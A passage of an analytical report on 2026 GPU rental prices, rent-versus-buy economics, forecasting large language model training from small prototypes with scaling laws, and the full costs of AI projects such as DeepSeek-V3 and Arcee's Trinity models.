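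Customers with less money had the most trouble renting chips. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), almost all new capacity in 2026 went into contracts of up to five years, because the large laboratories and cloud companies could raise money more easily. Rentals for terms under three years nearly stopped, so a project that wanted a large cluster for only a few months had the fewest chips available to it.

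Prices for some newer chips began to fall in November. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* reports that SpaceX cut the rent on small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per GPU to $10 to $12. That was close to what Anthropic and Google already paid for large clusters, so small customers had been paying roughly 25% to 55% more per GPU. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23% below the market price.

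凤凰网 reports that SemiAnalysis also found a 10% fall in contract prices for the B300 and GB300 in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts. SemiAnalysis attributes it to new supply rather than weaker demand:

- Nvidia and several partners plan to bring more than 600 megawatts of computing online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. That is enough power for about 290,000 GB300s.
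- SpaceX is building up to three gigawatts and intends to rent some of it out for short terms.
- New US export rules left about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had rented without a tenant.

Customers can now reserve up to 20,000 GB300s for use starting in February 2027. If each ran at the B200's 16-bit speed with 40% utilization, 20,000 of them would finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 58 days. If the price were $10 an hour per GPU, those 58 days would cost $278 million, but a one-year contract would cost $1.75 billion.

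Rents may not be falling for the clusters that large training runs need. 凤凰网 quotes Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, as saying that rents are falling mainly for groups of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without fast networking, while large clusters with fast links are still getting much more expensive. Musk benefits from high prices because he rents out hardware, though he was also trying to rent GB300s himself. If he is right, 1,000 linked GPUs for an hour now cost more than one GPU for 1,000 hours.

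It is too early to tell whether the shortage is ending. Parekh cites an index from the data company Ornn in which rental prices had fallen 24% for the B300 since mid-October and about 9% for the B200 since early November. But 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that Ornn's price for the B200 was $8.92 an hour in early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier.

### Why the rent on an old chip can rise

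Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to collapse once Blackwell chips arrived, because the newer chips do more for each dollar of purchase price. If customers could rent as many new chips as they wanted, nobody would pay more for an H100 than for the same amount of computing on a B200:

highest H100 rent = B200 rent / 2.5

The 2.5 is the ratio of the B200's speed to the H100's at 16 bits. In spring 2026 SemiAnalysis' composite rental price for a B200 was $3.68, so by this rule an H100 should have rented for no more than $1.47. The composite price for an H100 was $2.82.

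Customers paid nearly twice what the rule allows because they couldn't get enough B200s. New Blackwell clusters had waiting times of months, so a company that needed computing immediately had to take what was available. The number of chips is fixed in the short run, so rent depends on what the last customer to get a chip will pay. The owner's costs affect rent only by changing how many chips people buy for later.

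By late November the limit had risen. EconoTimes gives the B200's rent as $9.52, so by the same rule an H100 was worth renting at up to $3.81. At $2.95, the H100 was now about 22% cheaper than the B200 for each 16-bit operation. People who rented Blackwell chips for ordinary 16-bit training therefore did not get the better price-performance that buyers got.

Customers who run models have good reason to pay more for newer chips, because running models depends more on memory and fast links than on arithmetic. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and differs mainly in having more and faster memory, yet it rented for $6.88 in late November, 2.3 times the H100's price. A small developer who only wants to train may therefore do best with chips that are less useful for running models.

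According to Parekh's figures, the B200's rent rose 48% from late August to late November, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. A company that rented B200s and cut its own token prices by the same percentage would have needed to sell about 2.9 times as many tokens per GPU-hour to cover the same share of its rent. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the cheaper tokens to inexpensive open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Businesses used more AI, but their spending grew more slowly, which could eventually limit what they will pay for GPUs.

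### Rent or buy

The simplest way to compare buying with renting is to divide a chip's price by its hourly rent. An H100 that costs $26,000 to buy could be rented for the same money for about 11,000 hours at $2.35 an hour, or 15 months of constant use. For a complete system, which Patel and Nishball price at $31,250 per GPU, the equivalent is 18 months, not counting the buyer's spending on power, buildings or staff.

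A better comparison uses the full hourly cost of owning the hardware, which Patel and Nishball put at $1.42. Dividing that by the hourly rent gives the share of the year the hardware must be in use before owning becomes cheaper.

| Rent per hour | Months of rent equal to the chip's price | Months of rent equal to the full system's price | Use at which owning becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (October 2025) | 21 | 25 | 84% of the year |
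| $2.35 (March 2026) | 15 | 18 | 60% |
| $2.95 (late November 2026) | 12 | 14.5 | 48% |

At the March rent, owning the hardware is cheaper than renting for a developer who keeps it busy for more than about seven months a year, and constant use brings the saving to 40%. The higher rent in November lowered the threshold to less than six months. A developer who runs experiments all year and then serves users from the same machines is well above that threshold.

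For a single three-month run, the answer depends on the contract and on what happens to the hardware afterwards. These are the costs per H100, at $2.35 an hour to rent and $1.42 to own:

| Arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|
| Rent for three months | $5,100 |
| Rent for a year, use for three months | $20,600 |
| Own, with other work for the hardware afterwards | $3,100 |
| Own for a year, with the hardware idle after three months | $12,400 |

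Renting a machine for exactly three months costs less than half as much as owning one that sits idle afterward. If the shortest contract is a year, renting costs $8,200 more than owning. The renter may still prefer the contract, because the owner has to pay $31,250 at the start, while the renter pays a quarter of the year's rent in advance and the rest over time.

Most small developers would pay more than $1.42 an hour to own hardware. A complete system costs about $52,400 per GPU, based on Epoch AI's price for the chip and Cottier and colleagues' ratios for the rest of the system. If the system loses 32% of its value in a year, depreciation alone comes to about $1.93 an hour. Even with free electricity, a developer would have to keep the hardware busy for at least 82% of the year for owning to be cheaper than renting at $2.35 an hour.

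Borrowing widens the gap between large and small owners. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares a data center company that borrows at 7% with one that borrows at 15%. The neocloud CoreWeave pays about 7% on most of its debt because many of its customers have excellent credit ratings, but investors now want 15% to 16% on the bonds that pay for its next data centers. Repaying $31,250 over five years costs $0.87 an hour at 7% and $1.06 at 15%. Adding the extra 19 cents to the $1.42 would raise the threshold at the March rent from 60% of the year to 69%.

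Whether buying pays off also depends on future rents. 中财网 reports that at December 2026 prices a cloud company can earn back the cost of a B200 in about nine months. If the chip is rented out constantly at $8.92 an hour, that implies a cost of roughly $59,000 per GPU, ignoring running costs. If the rent fell back to $3.68, its level the previous spring, earning back the same sum would take 22 months. An owner who bought the hardware for one training run and planned to lease it out afterward would then recover much less than expected.

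A renter faces the opposite risk, that prices will rise before the prototype is ready. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) describes a plan by the Chicago exchange operator CME to list futures on H100 and B200 rents. A developer who expected to need 694,000 GPU-hours in a year's time could use these futures to offset a price increase. A rise from $2.35 to $2.95 per GPU-hour would otherwise add about $417,000 to the cost. The developer would still have to find 1,000 connected GPUs to rent.

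## How much can a small prototype show about a full-scale system?

A developer about to rent 1,000 GPUs for a month needs some idea of what the money will buy. Small test runs can predict the average error of a much larger language model quite well, as long as the training recipe stays the same. They are less reliable for predicting what the finished model will be able to do, or how well a method will work at full size if its benefits depend on scale.

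### The scaling law

During pretraining, the main stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its error, or loss, is high when it gives little probability to the tokens that actually come next. A loss of L corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L), so a loss of 2.91 means about 5% and a loss of 1.90 about 15%. A scaling law relates the loss to the computing used:

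L(C) = A × C^(−a) + L0

C is the number of FLOP in the training run. L0 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term is the loss that more computing can remove. The exponent a determines how quickly that term shrinks, and A determines its size. All three constants depend on the recipe and the data.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses A = 1070, a = 0.155 and L0 = 1.7 from earlier fits. The table gives the predicted losses and the cost of each run on H100s at $2.35 an hour and 40% utilization.

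| Training compute | Rental cost | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | $16 | 2.91 | 1.21 |
| 10^21 FLOP | $1,600 | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.90 | 0.20 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $163 million | 1.80 | 0.10 |

Each tenfold increase in computing removes 30% of the loss above the floor. Halving it takes nearly 90 times as much computing.

To find the constants for a new recipe, a developer subtracts a trial value of L0 from the loss of each small run and takes logarithms:

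ln(L − L0) = ln A − a × ln C

This is a straight line with slope −a. The developer tries different values of L0, keeps the one that fits best, and extends the line to the size of the planned run.

A small error in a fitted curve matters more the further the curve is extended. If the curve is correct at 10^21 FLOP but its exponent is too high by e, a run k times larger would need k^(e/a) times as much computing as planned to reach the predicted loss, where a is the true exponent. If the developer estimates 0.165 when the true exponent is 0.155, a run ten times larger would need 16% more computing than planned, one a thousand times larger 56% more, and one 100,000 times larger 110% more. For the thousandfold run, at 10^24 FLOP, the bill would rise from $1.6 million to $2.5 million.

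A wrong estimate of the floor, L0, can cause a larger error. A curve with L0 = 1.5 and a = 0.125 matches the original at 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP and differs from it by only 0.01 at 10^20. But at 10^24 it predicts a loss of 1.835 instead of 1.904. If the original curve is correct, reaching 1.835 would take 14 times as much computing as the second curve predicts.

Some researchers leave out the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published scaling laws and finds exponents of about 0.05 in those without a floor, compared with about 0.154 in a well-known law that has one. Both kinds of law can fit the same data. A curve without a floor that passes through the table's losses at 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP has an exponent of 0.052. However, it predicts a loss of 1.60 at 10^24 FLOP, which is below the original law's floor.

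### How well have forecasts of loss worked?

The best-known forecast comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a scaling law with a floor to models trained with the same methods as GPT-4 but at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. Shortly after the final training run began, it used this law to predict GPT-4's loss on some of its own code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate. If the run cost $40 million, as Cottier and colleagues estimate, the largest of the small models cost about $4,000. But OpenAI had already put a lot of work into software and training methods that behave predictably at every size, so a new team should not expect its first forecast to be as accurate.

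Inclusion AI's *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes a routine way to use such forecasts. The laboratory's largest open-weight model has a trillion parameters but uses only 51 billion of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts. To judge a new idea, the team trains five models with 500 million to 8 billion parameters and compares their losses with those of the existing recipe. The five runs together take roughly 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or $1,900 at the March 2026 rent. That is about 35% of the computing needed for a more traditional test, training one 16-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens.

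Inclusion AI reports that it can predict the final loss to within 0.01, and it used the results to design a model about 100 times larger. Each test needs little computing power, but only because the team had already run nearly a thousand experiments to learn how the best settings change with scale, and trained over 300 models to compare designs.

*ArchSpace* (2026) tested a scaling law on models with a billion parameters after fixing its constants on smaller runs. The law predicted the loss of one design to within 0.6%. For another design, its predictions were always too high, by about 1% on average. Those runs used about 130 tokens per parameter, while the longest of the earlier runs at that size had used about 10.

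Such errors are larger than they look, because loss falls slowly as computing increases. On the curve in the table, lowering the loss by 0.01 from its value at 10^24 FLOP takes 38% more computing, and lowering it by 1% takes 88% more.

Other researchers had found scaling laws unreliable for models with fewer than 100 million parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trace most of the problem to poorly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. They fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but predicted poorly, and with 256 it predicted accurately.

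Small models need this much tuning because fewer combinations of settings work well for them. Only 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The search is still cheap, because a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU. Even 256 hours on an H100 would cost about $600.

The laws remained reliable when Lourie and colleagues extended them about tenfold. Beyond that, laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs diverged, mainly because the samples gave very different estimates of the floor.

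Mistakes in small-scale experiments have wasted computing before. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more computing should increase a model's size much faster than its training data. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the error partly to how Kaplan's team counted parameters and adjusted the learning rate in small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at 2023 budgets, a developer following the older rule would have needed 3.7 times as much computing to reach the same loss as one following the newer rule.

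### Copying settings from a small model

Trying hundreds of combinations of settings is affordable for a small model but not for a very large one. Copying the best settings from a small model to a large one can fail badly, because the best learning rate changes with the size of the network. In one simple type of network, the best rate shifted about tenfold as the layers grew from 256 units wide to 8,192.

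*Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced a method called muTransfer. It adjusts each layer's starting values and learning rate according to the layer's width, so that a training step has about the same effect on a wide layer as on a narrow one. The best settings then stay nearly constant as the model gets wider, so a developer can tune a small model and reuse its settings in a large one without further tuning.

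| | BERT-large | GPT-3 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the large model | 350 million | 6.7 billion |
| Parameters in the small model | 13 million | 40 million |
| Tuning cost, as a share of training the large model once | about 100% | 7% |
| Loss with settings from muTransfer | 1.683 | 1.98 |
| Loss with earlier settings | 1.731 | 2.03 |

When the researchers copied settings to BERT-large without the adjustment, training broke down completely.

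The GPT-3 result is less certain, because the comparison model mistakenly used a different method for tracking the positions of words. The large model also ran into frequent numerical errors that the tuning had not prevented, so the researchers had to train it with 32-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit ones used for the original. On an H100, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has about a fifteenth of the 16-bit peak speed, so a developer who discovered such a problem during a rented run might not be able to afford the fix.

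Later tests give mixed results. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) extrapolated the best settings from two tiny models to one with 94 million parameters. The predicted values were too high by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, but this raised the loss by only 0.1% to 0.2%. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) compared muTransfer with fitting a scaling law for the learning rate itself, and the results cast doubt on muTransfer for large runs. *Scaling Categorical Flow Maps* (2026) tried a related method on a newer type of language model, tuning it on a version with 400 million parameters. Settings without the method's adjustments worked best, and the researchers trained their full model, with 1.7 billion parameters, without them. Developers can probably rely on copied settings for a standard design, but they have to check that the settings transfer to an unusual one.

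The prototype can also become part of the final system. *μpscaling small models* (2026) widened trained small models into larger ones and continued training. The larger models learned faster and reached a lower training loss than models trained from scratch. This is the closest current practice comes to the idea of a seed. However, the experiments used only moderate increases in width, and one widened image classifier did worse on new images despite its lower training loss.

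### From loss to ability

Customers pay for what a model can do, which is harder to forecast than its loss. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use a simple model to connect the two. Suppose that answering a question takes T tokens, all of which must be right, and that r is the loss above the floor. If the tokens are independent,

accuracy = e^(−r × T)

For answers of ten tokens, the losses in the table give an accuracy of 0.3% at 10^21 FLOP, 13% at 10^24 and 37% at 10^26. On a test with 1,000 questions, a prototype trained with 10^21 FLOP would get two or three right, and one trained with 10^19 would get none. The loss falls smoothly over the whole range, but the small models' test scores give almost no indication of how well larger models will do. This calculation assumes that tokens are independent, which real tokens are not, but *Understanding Emergent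 Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found a similar pattern on some real tasks, where performance began to improve only after the loss fell below a threshold.

OpenAI avoided part of this problem when it predicted how many programming problems GPT-4 would solve. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and gave them many attempts at each problem to measure low success rates. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. GPT-4 also did well on a reasoning test on which larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones, so extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a poor result.

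Such reversals are common enough to matter. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results and found that task performance closely followed a simple scaling trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

Models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities if they have the same loss, so a developer can compare two designs by loss alone. This doesn't work for comparing datasets. Inclusion AI tests its programming data by training models with about a billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens and then measuring how well they write code. It says this is a reliable guide to full-scale performance. Each test takes about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which costs $22,500 at the March rent, nearly 12 times as much as the five-model test of a design.

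### Methods that help mainly at scale

A prototype can also understate a good method's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. They trained versions with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the trend continued, the factor would have been about 77 at 2017 training budgets.

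Most later changes to the transformer helped about equally at every model size tested. The gains from different changes also overlapped. Together, all the changes since the LSTM cut the computing needed for a small model by a factor of 7.9, but multiplying the gains from separate tests gave a factor of 21.7. A developer who tests ideas one at a time and multiplies the gains will therefore overestimate their combined effect.

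Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods from 2012 to 2023 cut the computing needed by a factor of less than 100 for small models, but by a factor of 3,360 for a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the larger gain came from the transformer and the correction to Kaplan's rule. They extrapolated the 3,360 figure from tiny models and acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM could change it.

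An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found little sign of this effect. It fitted statistical models to published results and concluded that changes in the scaling exponent had contributed very little to progress. Controlled experiments are better evidence, because in published results newer methods tend to come with larger budgets. It therefore seems well supported that methods can depend on scale, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

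*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and suggests a reason. Developers may have found methods that favour large models because they were building ever larger models. If so, researchers with small budgets might find more methods that work well at small scale, though these would be less useful to someone who plans to rent a large computer.

The best protection against being misled by a small prototype is to test a method at several sizes and look at the trend. Inclusion AI did this and found that the advantage of its mixture-of-experts design grows with the amount of computing, so a test at a single small size would have understated it. Even a trend can be ambiguous, as Lourie and colleagues found when they compared two places to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. Their experiments used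 about as much computing as four or five training runs of a billion-parameter model. The arrangement that is now standard did better at the sizes they tested. But when they let each arrangement's fitted curve level off at its own minimum error, the curves crossed, predicting that the other arrangement would do better at larger sizes.

Inventing a method usually takes much less computing than proving that it works at scale. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 innovations used in the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more computing than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or on no more than eight H100s. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which would cost $65 at the March rental price.

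These figures leave out unpublished failed experiments and most later tests on larger models. Computing requirements also grew 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant amount, and Barnett calculates that the typical one would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Some methods need many chips but few operations. For example, researchers developed ZeRO, a way to divide a model's training among many GPUs, on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

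### Reinforcement learning and long reasoning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful approaches more likely. Models learn to reason at length mainly in this stage. Forecasting it is harder. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for a scaling law. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

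R(C) = R0 + (Rmax − R0) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R0 is that share at the start, and Rmax is the ceiling it approaches. M is the amount of computing at which R is halfway from R0 to Rmax, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

The researchers fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it accurately predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. That forecast covered only a doubling of compute, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a factor of 10,000. The researchers also based their forecast on the early part of the same run rather than on a smaller model, so a developer who relied on this method would already have paid for half of the run.

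Short tests can lead researchers to pick the wrong method. Some methods that did better at first had a lower ceiling and later fell behind. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other choices made training unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, so a shorter test would not have exposed the problem. Each test in the final comparisons ran for 16,000 GPU-hours on GB200s. At the B200's late-November rent of $9.52 an hour, one test would cost about $152,000.

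Developers can save some money by testing with shorter reasoning. Khatri and colleagues did most of their experiments with at most 12,288 tokens of reasoning per problem, and the same kind of curve still fit the results when they allowed much longer answers.

A good result in one subject may not carry over to others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models with 12 and 14 billion parameters on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The models came from different families, which suggests that a prototype should at least come from the same family as the full-scale model. Forecast accuracy also varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

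Results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Most often, the model solved more problems on its first try after training than before, but fewer when it had 1,024 tries. A prototype that does better with a single answer may therefore be a worse choice for a system that generates many answers and checks them.

### What to settle before the full run

A developer who plans a run of 10^24 FLOP can reduce the risk by first doing runs of 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP with the same recipe. These cost about $16,000 and $163,000, together 11% of the cost of the full run. If the estimated exponent is 0.01 too high, forecasting from 10^23 instead of 10^21 FLOP cuts the shortfall in computing from 56% to 16%. The 10^23 run takes about three days on 1,000 H100s. Doing it on the rented cluster also tests the connections between the chips, the number format and the recovery from hardware faults.

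These steps can show whether the settings work and which of several designs has the best trend, and they can predict the loss to within a few percent. They cannot show whether the full model will succeed at tasks on which every prototype fails, or rule out numerical errors that appear only late in the run. The forecast is also valid only if the recipe stays the same, so it would not have applied to Yudkowsky's plan to add features at the final stage.

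During the full run, the developer can compare the actual loss with the forecast and stop if the gap is large. But a developer who compares unfinished runs with one another and cancels those that are behind may cancel the best one. In *ArchSpace*, runs with lower learning rates had a lower loss for most of training, yet a run with a higher rate finished with the lowest loss because its loss fell more when the researchers reduced the rate at the end.

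## What does an AI project spend besides the final training run?

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs account for less than a quarter of spending on research computing at each of the three AI companies it has examined. The rest goes on experiments, failed runs, AI-generated training text and models that are never released. A project also has to pay for staff, data and the chips that run the model for users. The best-known low cost figure for a leading model, less than $6 million for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, covers almost none of these other costs.

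### Experiments cost more than final runs

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, according to Epoch AI, but only about $480 million went to the final runs of released models. Running models for users cost another $1.8 billion, not counting what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

The totals come from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. The documents list $1 billion of research computing as one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it doubled the amount. If it was spread over three, research and development would come to $6 billion, and the final runs' share would drop from 9.6% to 8%.

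Most of the $480 million is for GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, with each H100 rented at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Using the geometric mean of each range gives about $390 million. The low ends give $130 million and the high ends give $1.2 billion, so the estimate could be much too high or much too low.

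Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their computing expenses when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these expenses with the cost of training the models each company released, allowing a quarter's delay between spending and release. They converted each model's training operations into dollars with the usual formula, sampling utilization mostly from 15% to 35% and rent from $1.50 to $3 an hour.

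| Developer | Research computing | Share for final runs | Research computing for each dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax (a year to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai (a year to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. Without them, the share would be 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Z.ai's expenses include only computing bought from other companies, so its true share is probably lower than the table shows.

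Cottier and colleagues assumed a much smaller overhead. For models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, they estimated that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much computing in total as the final run alone. They counted the experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning behind a single model, whereas the company totals also include basic research, synthetic data and models that were never released. The company figures also measure money, and because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does, the gap is smaller when measured in operations.

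A team that wants one model and uses published methods should probably budget with the lower multiples. For a final run of 10^24 FLOP, which costs $1.6 million at the March 2026 rental price, those multiples give a total computing cost of $2 million to $6.5 million. The three companies' ratios give $7 million to $17 million.

Followers may need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's high share fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

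### Staff, electricity and users

Research staff are the other large expense. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B). Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of that cost, and energy made up 2% to 6%. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the number of named contributors rose from 25 to 284, and the cost of hardware for the whole development rose from $4 million to $90 million. These estimates leave out the cost of acquiring data.

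Cottier and colleagues also found that the cost of the final run for the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, it would reach $1 billion by 2027. Since then, the final run has become a poor guide to what a leading developer spends. GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, yet OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. For 2026, OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly triple the 2025 amount.

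Serving users costs money even when there are few of them. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, which is more than eight H100s can hold. Running one copy on two eight-GPU servers for a year costs about $330,000 at $2.35 per GPU-hour, whether or not anyone uses it.

### DeepSeek-V3 for $5.6 million

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The whole of its official training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. The headline price is those hours multiplied by an assumed rent:

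2.788 million × $2 = $5.6 million

The number of hours is plausible. At six operations per active parameter per token, the total is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the chips averaged about 33% of their 16-bit peak. At the late-November 2026 rent for an H100, the same hours would cost $8.2 million.

DeepSeek never presented this as the full cost. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, quotes DeepSeek's statement that the sum excludes earlier research and experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data." The sum also excludes salaries.

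An outside estimate puts the cost of DeepSeek's computing resources at several hundred times that of the final training run. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, believe that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia GPUs of the H100's generation, many of them weaker versions for the Chinese market. They estimate that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. If all 50,000 GPUs had been H800s, they could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in 56 hours.

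But DeepSeek-V3 cost less than the $1.6 billion, because the same machines also did other research, served users and worked for High-Flyer, the hedge fund that DeepSeek came from, and they kept most of their value after the run. A better guess, based on the ratios in the table, is that DeepSeek spent $25 million to $58 million on research computing for a final run of this size. Patel and colleagues estimate the workforce at about 150, so if each person cost $200,000 a year, salaries would add $30 million a year. A team spent several months developing one of the model's important features, which cuts the memory needed for each query by about 93%.

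The $5.6 million figure is still useful to someone who already has the training recipe, because repeating the run on rented chips would have cost roughly that much.

### Arcee rents 2,048 chips

Arcee AI, a San Francisco company with about 30 employees, came close to following seed-then-rent as a plan. Until 2025 it mostly adapted other developers' open-weight models, which it could do with 64 H100s. In July 2025 it released its first model trained from scratch, with 4.5 billion parameters. *The Trinity Manifesto*, published by Arcee, describes that model as an experiment to find out whether the company could train one. Arcee then trained two small mixture-of-experts models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, and used what it learned to train Trinity Large.

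| | Nano | Mini | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 billion | 26 billion | 400 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 1 billion | 3 billion | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Training compute, in FLOP | 6 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Hardware | 512 H200s | 512 H200s | 2,048 B300s |
| Days of pretraining | 30 | 45 | 33 |
| GPU-hours | 0.37 million | 0.55 million | 1.62 million |

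*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives the model sizes, token counts and hardware. Together, the two small models used 18% as many operations as the large model but well over half as many GPU-hours, though on slower chips.

In a statement that Interconnects reprinted, Arcee said it spent $20 million on four models over six months. That total covers computing, salaries, data, storage and operations, but VentureBeat wrongly attributed all of it to a single 33-day training run. At the spring 2026 rent of $3.68 an hour for each B200 chip, that run would have cost about $6 million, or 30% of the total. Arcee used B300s, which are newer, so it may have paid more.

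Preparing the training data also took a large cluster. Arcee's partner DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly by rewriting web pages in other styles and formats. In one month, this work used as many as 2,048 H100s at once. Running all of them for the whole month would have taken 1.5 million GPU-hours, nearly as many as the final run.

Trinity Large also fell far short of the 40% utilization that is a reasonable assumption for large H100 runs. If a B300 has the same 16-bit speed as a B200, the run averaged about 9% of peak speed. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the count of operations leaves out part of the work. The B300s were brand new and failed repeatedly until Nvidia improved the firmware. The data center also took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. Some versions of the training software didn't fully support the chip,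 and others ran slowly on it. A developer who budgets for 40% utilization on a first run with the latest hardware could run out of money long before it finishes.

The most serious problem did not appear in the small models. In its first ten days of training, Trinity Large behaved much like Nano and Mini until it had processed about a trillion tokens, when the mechanism that decides which parts of the network handle each token broke down. The team changed that mechanism, among other things, and the next run was stable. Ten days on this cluster cost about $1.8 million at $3.68 an hour. The company could not afford many more attempts, since the $20 million was nearly half of all the capital it had ever raised.

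Mini and Nano were more useful for finding practical faults. Fine-tuning both on its old 64-chip cluster caused Arcee so much trouble that it fine-tuned Trinity Large on the big cluster, with the software it had used for pretraining. The team also decided against 8-bit arithmetic, to limit the number of new things that could fail.

Arcee's technology chief, Lucas Atkins, said getting the cluster took "quite a while", and the company planned the smaller models around the date the cluster would be available. Thirteen people worked on the models every day. The Decoder reports that the reasoning version of Trinity Large did well on tests of agents but fell behind on general reasoning.

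Arcee's chief executive said that almost every leading venture capital firm had turned the company down, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 凤凰网. By September 2026, new investors valued it at more than $1 billion, according to *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026). The timing of the 33-day run helped, because it would have cost over $15 million at the B200's rent in late November 2026, $9.52 an hour.

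### A public model and an academic study

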